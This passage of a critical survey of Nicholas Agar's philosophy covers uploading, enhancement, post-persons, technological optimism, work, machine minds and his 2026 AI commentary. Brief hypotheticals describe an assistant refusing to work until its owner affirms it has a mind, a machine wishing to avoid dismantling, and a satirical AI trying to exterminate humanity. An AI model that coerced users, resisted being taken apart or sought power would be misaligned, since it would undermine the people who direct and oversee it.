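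For the second step, Agar uses a standard biological definition of a species as a population whose members can breed with one another but not with outsiders. He thinks there is a good chance that radical enhancement would create barriers to reproduction. Blackford doubts this because people who had stopped ageing might still attract ordinary humans and have children with them. He adds that Agar barely needs the claim, since if extreme longevity weakened people's attachments to those they love, that would be a loss whether or not they still belonged to *Homo sapiens*.

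Falao (2016), in *From Humanity to Posthumanity*, calls the argument circular, because being human does not oblige anyone to remain human. This objection would defeat the argument if Agar valued humanity only because he is human, but he points to particular things that people care about and predicts that radical enhancement would make them lose those things. Blackford's objection is harder to answer. He doubts that there are many values all humans share, and suspects that those they do share include impatience with human limits. If so, human values could favour radical enhancement, at least for some people.

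### Betting on a mind in a computer

Agar's best-known argument from the book is about uploading, the transfer of a person's mind to a computer. He calls the argument Searle's Wager, after the philosopher John Searle. Searle imagines himself in a room, following an English rule book that tells him which Chinese characters to hand out in response to the ones he receives. Chinese speakers outside would think he understood them, but he knows no Chinese. He concludes that a computer, which also manipulates symbols by rules, does not think. If he is right, an upload would talk like the person it replaced but have no mind.

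Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, does not try to settle whether Searle is right. He asks what a sensible person should do without knowing, assuming that uploading destroys the original brain. There are four possible outcomes:

| | Computers can have minds | Computers cannot have minds |
|---|---|---|
| **Refuse to upload** | A: You live, with whatever enhancements a biological brain allows | B: You live, with the same enhancements, and have avoided death |
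| **Upload** | C: You live, with far greater enhancements | D: You are dead, and a mindless machine has replaced you |

A person who uploads gains C − A if computers can have minds and loses B − D if they cannot. Agar supposes that the person is 80 per cent confident that computers can have minds. On an ordinary expected-value calculation, uploading is then worthwhile only if 0.8 × (C − A) is greater than 0.2 × (B − D), so the extra benefit of a digital life would have to be more than a quarter of what the person would lose by dying.

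Agar argues that a person killed by uploading would lose an enormous amount. Uploading requires a complete understanding of the brain and of how to convert its workings into computation, so he expects de Grey's therapies to arrive first. A person offered an upload would then be healthy and would be risking perhaps a thousand years of life. He thinks the gain would be small by comparison. Most people would prefer a one-in-ten chance of $1 million to a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million, although both are worth $100,000 on average, because the first million already buys most of what they want. Likewise, moderate enhancement would already give people health and long life, make foreign languages easy to learn, and improve their bridge game. Agar even suspects that moderate enhancement may be better than a successful upload, since a vastly more intelligent being might stop caring about its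 own children. In that case uploading would be a bad choice even for someone certain of surviving it.

Agar does not expect a test to remove the doubt about whether uploads would be conscious. Surgeons might replace the part of a patient's brain that does arithmetic with a chip and ask her whether multiplying felt any different. She might notice no change, whether the chip was thinking or only sending her the answers. Uploads would insist that they were conscious, but if Searle is right, they would do so even if they were not.

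In *Searle's Wager*, Neil Levy (2011) attacked the principle behind the bet, without taking a side on whether uploading would be rational. He had praised *Humanity's End* as the first cogent case for opposing radical enhancement. Agar had written in the book that Searle's chance of being right need only be above zero: "This is all that the Wager requires." Levy argued that Pascal could say this about God because he was offering an infinite reward, but that with finite stakes the principle would rule out almost everything. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) gives two of Levy's examples in its account of the debate: crossing the road, and using brain implants, which Agar accepts although they too might extinguish consciousness if current theories of the brain are wrong.

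Agar conceded the point in *On the irrationality of mind-uploading* (2012). He had already partly conceded it in the 2011 article, where he repeated the sentence Levy objected to but also said that a tiny probability would not be enough. In the reply he argues that the risk is large enough to matter. He appeals to epistemic modesty, the principle that when informed people with no ulterior motive disagree with you, you should take seriously the possibility that they are right. He imagines an all-knowing being offering a bet that pays you a small sum if your philosophical convictions are true and kills you if they are false. Agar is fairly sure that everything is physical, but he would not take that bet.

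*Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* (2014), a blog post on the exchange, objects that this second bet merely restates the first. The objection seems right, because modesty is a reason not to treat Searle's view as almost impossible, but it does not establish how probable the view is or how much risk is too much. The argument therefore depends heavily on Agar's claim that the gain is small.

Levy disputed that claim too, arguing that people who had already enhanced their bodies might find a digital life far more attractive than we do, just as a man of fifty may learn bridge because he expects to enjoy it when he retires. Agar answers that the retired bridge player is still living a recognisably human life. Kurzweil expects uploaded minds to spread until intelligence fills the universe, and Agar thinks such minds might lose their individuality. According to the blog post, uploads need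 not expand in this way, but if they don't, it is unclear what they would gain over a healthy and indefinitely long biological life.

Agar also allows that uploading could be rational for someone with an incurable disease. This exception is wider than it looks, because his forecast that life extension will arrive first does not help a dying person who cannot yet benefit from it.

### Changes that people would be glad of afterwards

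Agar spent most of *Humanity's End* criticising other people's proposals. In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2013, or 2014 in some catalogues), he sets out his own alternative. He attributes to transhumanists an "objective ideal", on which an enhancement is worth more the more it increases an ability. He prefers an "anthropocentric ideal", on which people judge an enhancement by human standards, and a smaller improvement may be worth more than a larger one.

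He supports this by distinguishing what an ability produces from what is valuable in exercising it. A scientist with a vastly better brain might cure more diseases, and Agar does not dispute that this would be useful. But he thinks the value of an activity to the person doing it rises with enhancement only up to a point and then falls. Part of his explanation is that people understand one another by imagining themselves in the other's place. Anyone who has kicked a ball can imagine a little of what it is like to be the footballer Lionel Messi, but nobody can do the same for a player with robotic powers. He also thinks a chess player with the computer Deep Blue in her head would win more games but miss the experience of slowly developing a talent. Leonard Fleck, who reviewed the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, replies that such a player might still show ingenuity, and that brilliant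 descendants would find problems hard enough for them.

The book's central idea is transformative change, a change in someone's mental or physical characteristics that causes and warrants a significant change in how she evaluates her experiences, beliefs or achievements. Agar illustrates it with *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, a film in which aliens take over people as they sleep. The victims keep their memories but lose love, ambition and faith. They cooperate better, no longer suffer rejection or failure, and urge everyone else to join them. Someone who is still human has strong reason to stay awake, even if she can predict that she would be content after the change.

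On Agar's account, radical enhancement can't be defended by saying that the people who undergo it will be glad they did, because their gladness would come from values that the change itself had given them. He grants that some transformative changes are good, including growing up. But he worries that a bad one may be "rationally irreversible", because those who have undergone it can no longer see what was wrong with it.

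Blackford replies that people make such choices all the time. They have children, join the army or train as doctors, knowing that their values will change, and they can do so sensibly because they already value being open to change. He still sees a reason for caution, because nobody has been radically enhanced and so nobody can say what it is like. But that reason would weaken once a few people had tried it, whereas Agar's is meant to hold even then.

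### Vague limits and the charge of bias

McBain finds the defence of moderate enhancement unsatisfying and wonders where its limits lie. The Progress Educational Trust's review of *Truly Human Enhancement* objects that there is no fixed human norm to measure against, since people constantly reshape themselves through technology and culture. Agar admits that the boundary is vague and confines his argument to clear cases, such as running a marathon in fifteen minutes. This is a fair answer, because a distinction can be useful without being sharp, but it does not deal with gradual change. If moderate enhancement means staying close to what is *currently* possible, each generation could go a little further than the last and eventually reach abilities that Agar would call radical. Falao thinks Agar could accept enhancement in small steps over many generations, and Blackford recommends that route.

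The other common complaint is that Agar is merely biased towards his own kind. Fleck compares him to the Romans who feared Christians and the American segregationists who feared integration, all of whom saw a change as a threat to their deepest values. Agar answers that racism and sexism harm people who exist, while a preference against creating posthumans, which he calls "mere existential prejudice", harms nobody. Species-relativism gives him a second answer, since he need only claim that human lives are better for humans, not that they are better than posthuman ones. Neither answer fully meets Fleck's point, because the segregationists were also judging by their own values, and those values were wrong. Agar needs a way to tell when people should keep their present values and when they should let a change correct them.

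### Beings who would matter more than people

The charge of bias is most serious for an argument Agar makes about morality, not just prudence. In *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong* (2012) and the last chapters of *Truly Human Enhancement*, he considers "post-persons", beings with a higher moral status than persons. Moral status here means how much a being counts in its own right, not how well it behaves. Agar's first book had ranked living things, and he now considers what would follow if humans were no longer at the top.

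The philosopher Allen Buchanan doubts that post-persons are possible because he regards personhood as a threshold. Anyone who can reason about what to do and hold others to account has passed it, and reasoning better does not raise their moral status. Agar replies that some thresholds hold only for moderate differences. A language school may put students of varying ability in the same intermediate class, but a much better student goes into the advanced one. A threshold of this sort is compatible with the equality of all existing people.

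Buchanan also asks what the higher standard would be. Agar thinks we should expect to be unable to describe it. If the standard is a way of reasoning, anyone who properly understood it could reason that way, at least haltingly, and would already meet the standard. He recommends deferring to minds better than ours, as he defers to mathematicians who tell him that 0.99 recurring equals 1. He thinks such minds would probably find a status above our own.

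His case against creating post-persons starts from how people treat animals. Most people would save a person from a burning building before a cat, and many accept lethal experiments on animals to find cures for human diseases. Post-persons might be justified in treating us the same way. Agar describes them as "morally needy" beings whose needs would take precedence over ours. He argues that nobody has a duty to create them, and that we can avoid having to meet their needs by not creating them.

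Sparrow (2012), in *The perils of post-persons*, applauded this conclusion, but Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, did not. Rhesus monkeys are worse off because humans exist, and Agar infers that we would likewise be worse off if post-persons existed. Douglas points out that humans often mistreat monkeys, while Agar assumes that post-persons would treat us only as morality allows. Douglas argues that post-persons might owe us compensation and provide it.

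Douglas also imagines a world of animals without people, and an observer who can add people to it. Adding them would harm the animals, but it is far from clear that it would be wrong, because many of the people would have rich lives. The same may be true of creating post-persons. And if post-persons were existing people who had gained from enhancement and kept their identities, Agar could not set their interests aside as those of merely possible beings. *Is Agar biased against 'post-persons'?* (2013) likewise grants that a higher status is possible and disputes only whether its consequences would be as bad as Agar says. Agar answered his commentators in *Still afraid of needy post-persons* (2013).

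## Technology, work and machines that might have minds (2015–2026)

In *The Sceptical Optimist* (2015), Agar moved from technologies that change people to technologies that change the world around them, and asked how much happier the latter make people. He argues against "radical optimists", who, according to NetGalley's listing for the book, claim that accelerating technical progress will soon end poverty, disease and ignorance and make people happier. Agar does not reject technology, and in a Founding Fuel interview about the book he advises approaching a new technology as an informed customer approaches a house, looking at what is good and bad about it before deciding.

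### Getting used to progress

Agar's main idea in the book is hedonic normalisation, the process by which people come to accept the conditions they grow up with, including technology, as normal. He summarised it in *Why a technologically enhanced future will not be as good as we think* (2015), an Oxford University Press blog post. Humans can flourish in the Arctic or the Kalahari Desert, and a child raised high in the Himalayas finds life there normal. Agar thinks people adjust to the technology of their time in the same way. Ancient Romans would have thought a petrol car miraculous, New Yorkers today find it boring, and people in twenty-third-century Cairo may find it primitive and dirty.

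He argues that people misjudge other periods because they imagine visiting them. A traveller from today, stranded in Pompeii, would be miserable among the dung, rotting vegetables and flies in the streets. But the Pompeians had grown up with those streets, so the traveller's misery is a poor guide to how they felt. The same mistake makes the future look too good. Someone from our time who woke up on a twenty-third-century starship would be thrilled, but people who had grown up with starships would not be. A new technology may greatly please the first generation to have it, but much of that benefit wears off as later generations take it for granted.

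A reader of the post asked why the Pompeians would have wanted cleaner streets if they were used to dirty ones. Agar replied that people can be used to conditions without finding them perfect, and that such conditions depress them less than they would depress an outsider. On this view, technology makes life better, but by less than people expect.

The size of the effect presumably depends on the technology. People may get used to smelly streets more easily than to toothache or the deaths of their children, so medicine probably keeps more of its value than a faster car does. The theory also concerns how happy people feel while they are alive. A vaccine that gives a woman forty more years adds whatever happiness those years contain, even if she never thinks about the vaccine.

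Agar's practical concern is recklessness, because people who overestimate how much happier progress will make them are more likely to accept its dangers. He expects the rush towards new technology to create threats as serious as climate change and nuclear weapons. According to Library Journal's review of *The Sceptical Optimist*, he also counts opportunity costs, meaning what people give up to pursue a technology.

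In *Truly Human Enhancement*, Agar told people to judge radical enhancement by their present values, whereas here he warns them against judging other ages by their present reactions. The two positions are compatible because the first is about what is worth choosing and the second is about how happy people feel. Hedonic normalisation gives him another reason to doubt the promised benefits of enhancement, since people born to thousand-year lives would presumably find such lives normal.

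### Paid work with other people

Agar accepts that machines will take over many jobs. In a 2022 interview with UVA Law, he says they will be better than people at finding anomalies in ultrasound scans and will crash planes less often than human pilots. On his website, he bluntly describes the message of *How to Be Human in the Digital Economy* (2019): "You shouldn't marry a machine and nor should you accept a cyber-barista." The book proposes a social-digital economy, in which machines do data-intensive work and people do work that depends on human contact.

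He bases this proposal on the claim that humans are an "obligatorily gregarious" species, one whose members do badly alone. He points out that solitary confinement is a kind of torture even for a prisoner who gets enough food. In a 2020 Project Syndicate interview, *Nicholas Agar Says More*, he credits the neuroscientist John Cacioppo, whose book on loneliness compared its health effects with those of smoking.

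Agar also thinks that enjoyable work is unfairly distributed. The best-paid people tend to like their jobs most. The actor Matt Damon could afford to stop working and probably loves what he does, but many Uber drivers would stop if they could. Agar wants to create jobs that are both sociable and decently paid.

His favourite example comes from France. People there now send few letters, so postal workers had less to do, and some were probably about to lose their jobs. A programme paid them to visit and talk to isolated older people during their rounds. The workers kept their jobs, and the older people had company. Agar read about the programme in the *New Yorker* and calls it genius.

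Livermore, the interviewer, answers him as a sceptical economist might. In textbook economics, work is something unpleasant that people do for money. If machines produced plenty and society shared it fairly, people could run a community centre or an art gallery as volunteers. Volunteering would still give them a reason to leave the house, as signing up for a yoga class does. Livermore sees no obvious need for wages in such a world.

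Agar doesn't insist that paid work is the only solution, but he worries about relying on volunteers. People already watch more television than they predict they will, so many might stay at home. Those who did volunteer would tend to help people like themselves, and he admits he would feel most comfortable helping Australasians who sound like him. A Starbucks employee, however, has to serve whoever comes in, and Agar thinks colleagues from different backgrounds lose much of their distrust when they share a task. His ideal society would give to everyone according to their needs, but he defends paid work as "a mechanism that we currently have that works".

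Agar's point about mixing is stronger than his point about television. A volunteer scheme could give people set hours, but volunteers are free to leave if they dislike the people they have to help, and a wage gives them a reason to stay. But Agar mentions a study of children who read more when adults paid them and stopped when the money stopped, and he says he has no answer to it. If paying people for sociable work has the same effect, someone will have to keep paying them indefinitely, even when a machine would do the job for less, and Agar does not say in the interview who that would be.

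Livermore also asks whether the proposal is paternalistic, since it uses jobs to push people into company they would not choose. Agar compares company with exercise. Most people know a walk would do them good, but stay in front of the television unless something prompts them to go out.

Agar dismisses robots that keep lonely people company. He calls a relationship with one "an option of desperation", and says that humans are already good at befriending each other and should leave machines to fly the planes. Research on loneliness supports only part of this view, since it gives good reason to think that isolation harms people but does not show whether a machine's company would relieve the harm. Agar might reply that a lonely person needs another mind and not just conversation, but that reply would work only if the machine had no mind.

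### Alex and Sam

In *How to Treat Machines that Might Have Minds*, Agar (2019) considers how people should treat such machines without trying to settle the decades-old debate about whether machines can think. The paper appeared in print in *Philosophy & Technology* in 2020. As he had with mind-uploading, Agar advises people to act on their credences, or degrees of belief, rather than simply on the theory they find most convincing. He appeals again to epistemic modesty, and adds that later philosophers may find better arguments. The overconfidence that can help a speaker win a seminar debate is dangerous in someone deciding whether to destroy a machine.

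In the first of his two examples, a researcher has built Alex, a machine whose conversation nobody can tell from a human's. Over many days Alex has talked about many subjects, reflected on what makes its existence meaningful and expressed what seems to be a considered wish to go on existing. The researcher now wants to dismantle Alex and use the parts in a better model. This is like scrapping a prototype car if Alex has no mind, but morally equivalent to murder, or at least to reckless manslaughter, if it has one.

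If the researcher is 70 percent confident that machines cannot think, that leaves a 30 percent chance that dismantling Alex is a terrible wrong. Agar compares the researcher to a chef who prepares ten plates of pasta, poisons three and serves a customer one at random. The customer will probably be fine, but the chef has still acted immorally.

Agar suggests that it may be right to give a credence of .001 to the claim that a tree suffers when someone cuts it down, and that people who fell trees can generally ignore such a remote possibility. (In *Life's Intrinsic Value* he had argued that trees matter for other reasons.) But the chance that Alex has a mind is 300 times as great, and the possible wrong is at least as serious.

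Agar does not say where between .001 and .3 a risk becomes large enough to matter, and real estimates fall in that range. Closer To Truth's sceptical essay *If a computer could speak we could not understand it* describes an interview with a man who works on "model welfare". He reports that the three people who have thought most about whether current AI is conscious put the probability at 0.15, 1.5 and 15 per cent. The lowest figure is close to the .001 that Agar lets people ignore, and the highest is half the .3 that he says should stop the researcher. On Agar's approach, these three people might have to treat the same machine very differently.

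How much we would give up by being cautious also matters. The chef gains nothing worth having by poisoning the pasta, but the researcher wants Alex's parts for a better machine. Agar cites Erica Neely, who recommends erring on the side of caution in such cases. By her reasoning, it is better for the researcher to do without the parts than to risk making a being with a mind suffer. This is convincing for one machine but less so for a company that would have to keep every model it had ever built. Levy's criticism of the uploading argument also applies here, because Agar still needs a way to decide how much risk is too much.

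The second example is about prudence. You have been exchanging messages for months with Sam, an attractive person you met on a dating site, when you discover that Sam is an android with a computer for a brain. This time, suppose your credence that Sam has a mind is .7. There is a .3 chance that you will spend your life with a partner who could never feel anything for you. Agar compares this with hiring a private detective to find out whether your partner secretly despises you and is waiting to inherit your money. Many people would find it unbearable if the detective said that their partner was sincere but put the odds at only .7.

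Agar denies that turning Sam down is like refusing to date someone because of their race. He says that racist beliefs are plainly false, whereas serious philosophers defend the view that computers cannot think. He adds that people know from their own case that a biological brain can produce feelings, but have no such evidence about computers. A referee for the journal suggested that Sam might still be offended. Agar answers that the reasons for refusing are mainly prudential and should not cause the offence that a racist reason would.

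His advice therefore favours Alex and counts against Sam, although both might be equally likely to have minds. This is consistent because the consequences of a mistake differ, so one person could reasonably refuse both to destroy a machine and to marry it.

### What a perfect imitation would prove

Agar then asks what people should think if engineers built a digital machine that behaved like an intelligent human. Such a machine would not refute Searle's Chinese room argument, which already allows for a perfect imitation. But Agar argues that it should make even Searle's followers more confident that the future will contain thinking machines, unless they were already certain either way. They could doubt this forecast because engineers may never build a machine that acts like a person, or because such a machine might have no mind. Building one would remove only the first reason for doubt.

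He compares the machine to a bloody knife found in Ralph's possession. The knife makes it more likely that Ralph is a murderer and also that he cut his hand while slicing bread. Both become more likely because the knife counts against a third possibility, that Ralph is innocent and has no knife.

A follower of Searle might, for example, give a credence of .3 to future machines that think and act like people, .56 to machines that act like people without thinking, and .14 to machines that never do either. Once engineers have built a machine that acts like a person, the last possibility is ruled out. The other two credences total .86, so the .3 rises to about .35 (.3/.86), and the credence that machines cannot think falls from .7 to about .65. Agar uses the same fall as an illustration and notes that someone at .65 could still defend Searle in a seminar. He says that everyone should become more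 confident that machines can think, but a follower of Searle who had always been sure that the engineers would succeed would have almost nothing to revise.

Kurzweil predicts that people will accept machines as conscious because the machines will be able to make them laugh and cry, and will get mad at anyone who disagrees. Agar replies that fear of an angry machine is a reason to be polite to it but isn't evidence that it has a mind. If a phone's assistant refused to work until its owner said "you have a mind", the owner might well say so without believing it.

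Agar expects habit to play a part in convincing people that machines have minds. Pascal advised people who wanted to believe in God to go to church, in the hope that belief would follow. Agar thinks a small, rational increase in credence could lead people to talk to machines as if they had minds, and that in time people would stop wondering whether the machines did. Most of this change would come from habit, so widespread belief in machine minds would be weak evidence that they exist.

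Other philosophers would rather avoid the problem. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, recommend that people avoid designing AIs whose moral status is unclear, and Joanna Bryson would limit what robots can do so that nobody need doubt that they are mindless. Agar thinks that engineers can be much surer of building a machine without a mind than of building one with a mind. To be sure that a machine had a mind, they would need a theory of consciousness that made them about as confident about AIs as people are about each other, and no such theory exists. This is a good reply to anyone who hopes to create an AI that certainly has a mind, but it doesn't count against Bryson's policy. Agar's advice is for people who, like Alex's maker, have already built a machine that might have a mind.

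In *Can Machines Be People*, Sparrow questions whether arguments alone can decide a machine's moral standing. He would also consider what tone of voice, emotions and facial expression would suit a serious claim that a machine's life mattered as much as a person's. Agar's researcher could have a credence of .3 that Alex has a mind without being able to imagine grieving for it. Agar could answer that people have often failed to grieve for those they should have grieved for. In *What do we owe to Novel Synthetic Beings and how can we be sure?*, McKeown argues that consciousness is not the only thing that matters morally, because a being's body shapes what it can do and what it values. If so, the researcher would need more than a credence that Alex has a mind to know what Alex is owed.

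### The horizon bias

Agar returned to his older subject in *Dialogues on Human Enhancement* (2023), a set of conversations supervised by a philosopher called Sophie. Olen thinks there is no such thing as too much enhancement, Winston opposes all of it, and Eugenie tries to separate the acceptable technologies from the rest. Eugenie's moderate position is close to the one Agar had defended under his own name, but the dialogue form lets him give her opponents an imagination and conviction that they might lack in an ordinary monograph.

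In *How to Think about Progress* (2024), Agar, Whatley and Weijers extend the case against radical optimism. *The Sceptical Optimist* was about how much people would gain if a technology worked. The later book is also about how soon it is likely to work. Its main idea is the horizon bias, the tendency to believe that anything people can imagine doing with technology is within reach. Agar had warned of the same bias in a May 2020 article, according to a list of his work at Project Syndicate.

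Agar and colleagues argue that the bias lasts because people remember the inventions that worked and forget what others had promised. In the early 1970s, cancer researchers expected new chemotherapies to defeat the disease within five years. Fifty years later, the authors say, these treatments have barely reduced overall cancer mortality. They compare the public to gamblers playing for a mystery prize. A gambler who dreams of a Porsche but wins a free steak dinner forgets the Porsche and plays again.

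The authors accept that some inventions, such as indoor plumbing, exceeded all expectations, and that Covid-19 vaccines arrived quickly. Showing that forecasts are too hopeful on average would require counting the successes and failures, not just citing a few famous disappointments. Their complaint about priorities is more persuasive. People like technical solutions partly because they can adopt them with so little sacrifice. Thinking about laboratory-grown steak is more pleasant than thinking about eating less meat, so social and political remedies get less attention than they deserve.

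### Universities, doctors and generals

Since moving to Waikato, Agar has written often for the press, and in 2026 much of this writing was about AI. In May he discussed cheating in *The AI Disruption and the Promise of the Humanities* (2026), written for Australia's public broadcaster, the ABC. After a day of marking, he is sure that he has read a lot of AI-written work, but he can't be certain about any particular essay. He calls this "epistemic smearing". The evidence of cheating is spread across the whole class, so it can't justify accusing a particular student, just as a high murder rate can't justify convicting a particular suspect. Agar fears that markers determined to punish somebody will fall back on prejudice and pick out students who seem foreign to them.

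He also describes talking to academics from China and Brazil after the launch of ChatGPT. Their first thoughts were about publishing rather than cheating. Journals had rejected their papers for bad English rather than bad ideas, and they hoped a chatbot would help. Agar wants universities to welcome such people and to be less eager to punish. He doesn't explain in the article how teachers should find out what a student has learned. In 2021 he had proposed abolishing the traditional term paper, which would remove the easiest thing to fake but leave teachers needing a replacement. In another piece for the ABC, Agar accuses professors of hypocrisy if they punish students for using AI while publishing with companies whose journals help to train it. He says they should go easier on students or stop publishing with those companies.

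Agar's piece on healthcare followed OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT Health, which lets patients upload their medical records and ask about them. Tan (2026), in *AI-informed patients*, reports that about 230 million people a week were already putting health questions to ChatGPT, and urges family doctors to help patients use such tools well while pressing for safeguards. Agar is harsher on the profession. He proposes using the threat of AI to "bully medical businesses" into treating hard-pressed patients better, and says that specialists must improve if they are to be worth saving from automation. This is a harder line than he took in 2019, when he wanted to keep people in jobs that depend on human contact, though a specialist with no time to talk to patients would have a weak claim to such a job.

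The ABC published Agar's article *Are human beings fit for the next AI war?* in April 2026, during the war in Iran, which he calls the First AI War. He expects AI to replace human soldiers and generals, and asks which should be replaced first. He notes that company bosses are keener to automate their badly paid staff than themselves, and sees the same bias in war, where ordinary soldiers are treated as replaceable and leaders are not. He wants a "moral audit" after the war to consider whether nations should hand their grand strategy to an AI under strict democratic control. He thinks such an AI might make more coherent choices than attention-seeking leaders do. People might then be left to check that target lists don't include primary schools, and to take the blame for mistakes.

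The article is partly satire, and Agar also imagines a future AI that tries to exterminate humanity. But the proposal needs more detail, because he does not explain how voters would control a machine's war plans. They already find it hard to control a human leader's, which are often secret.
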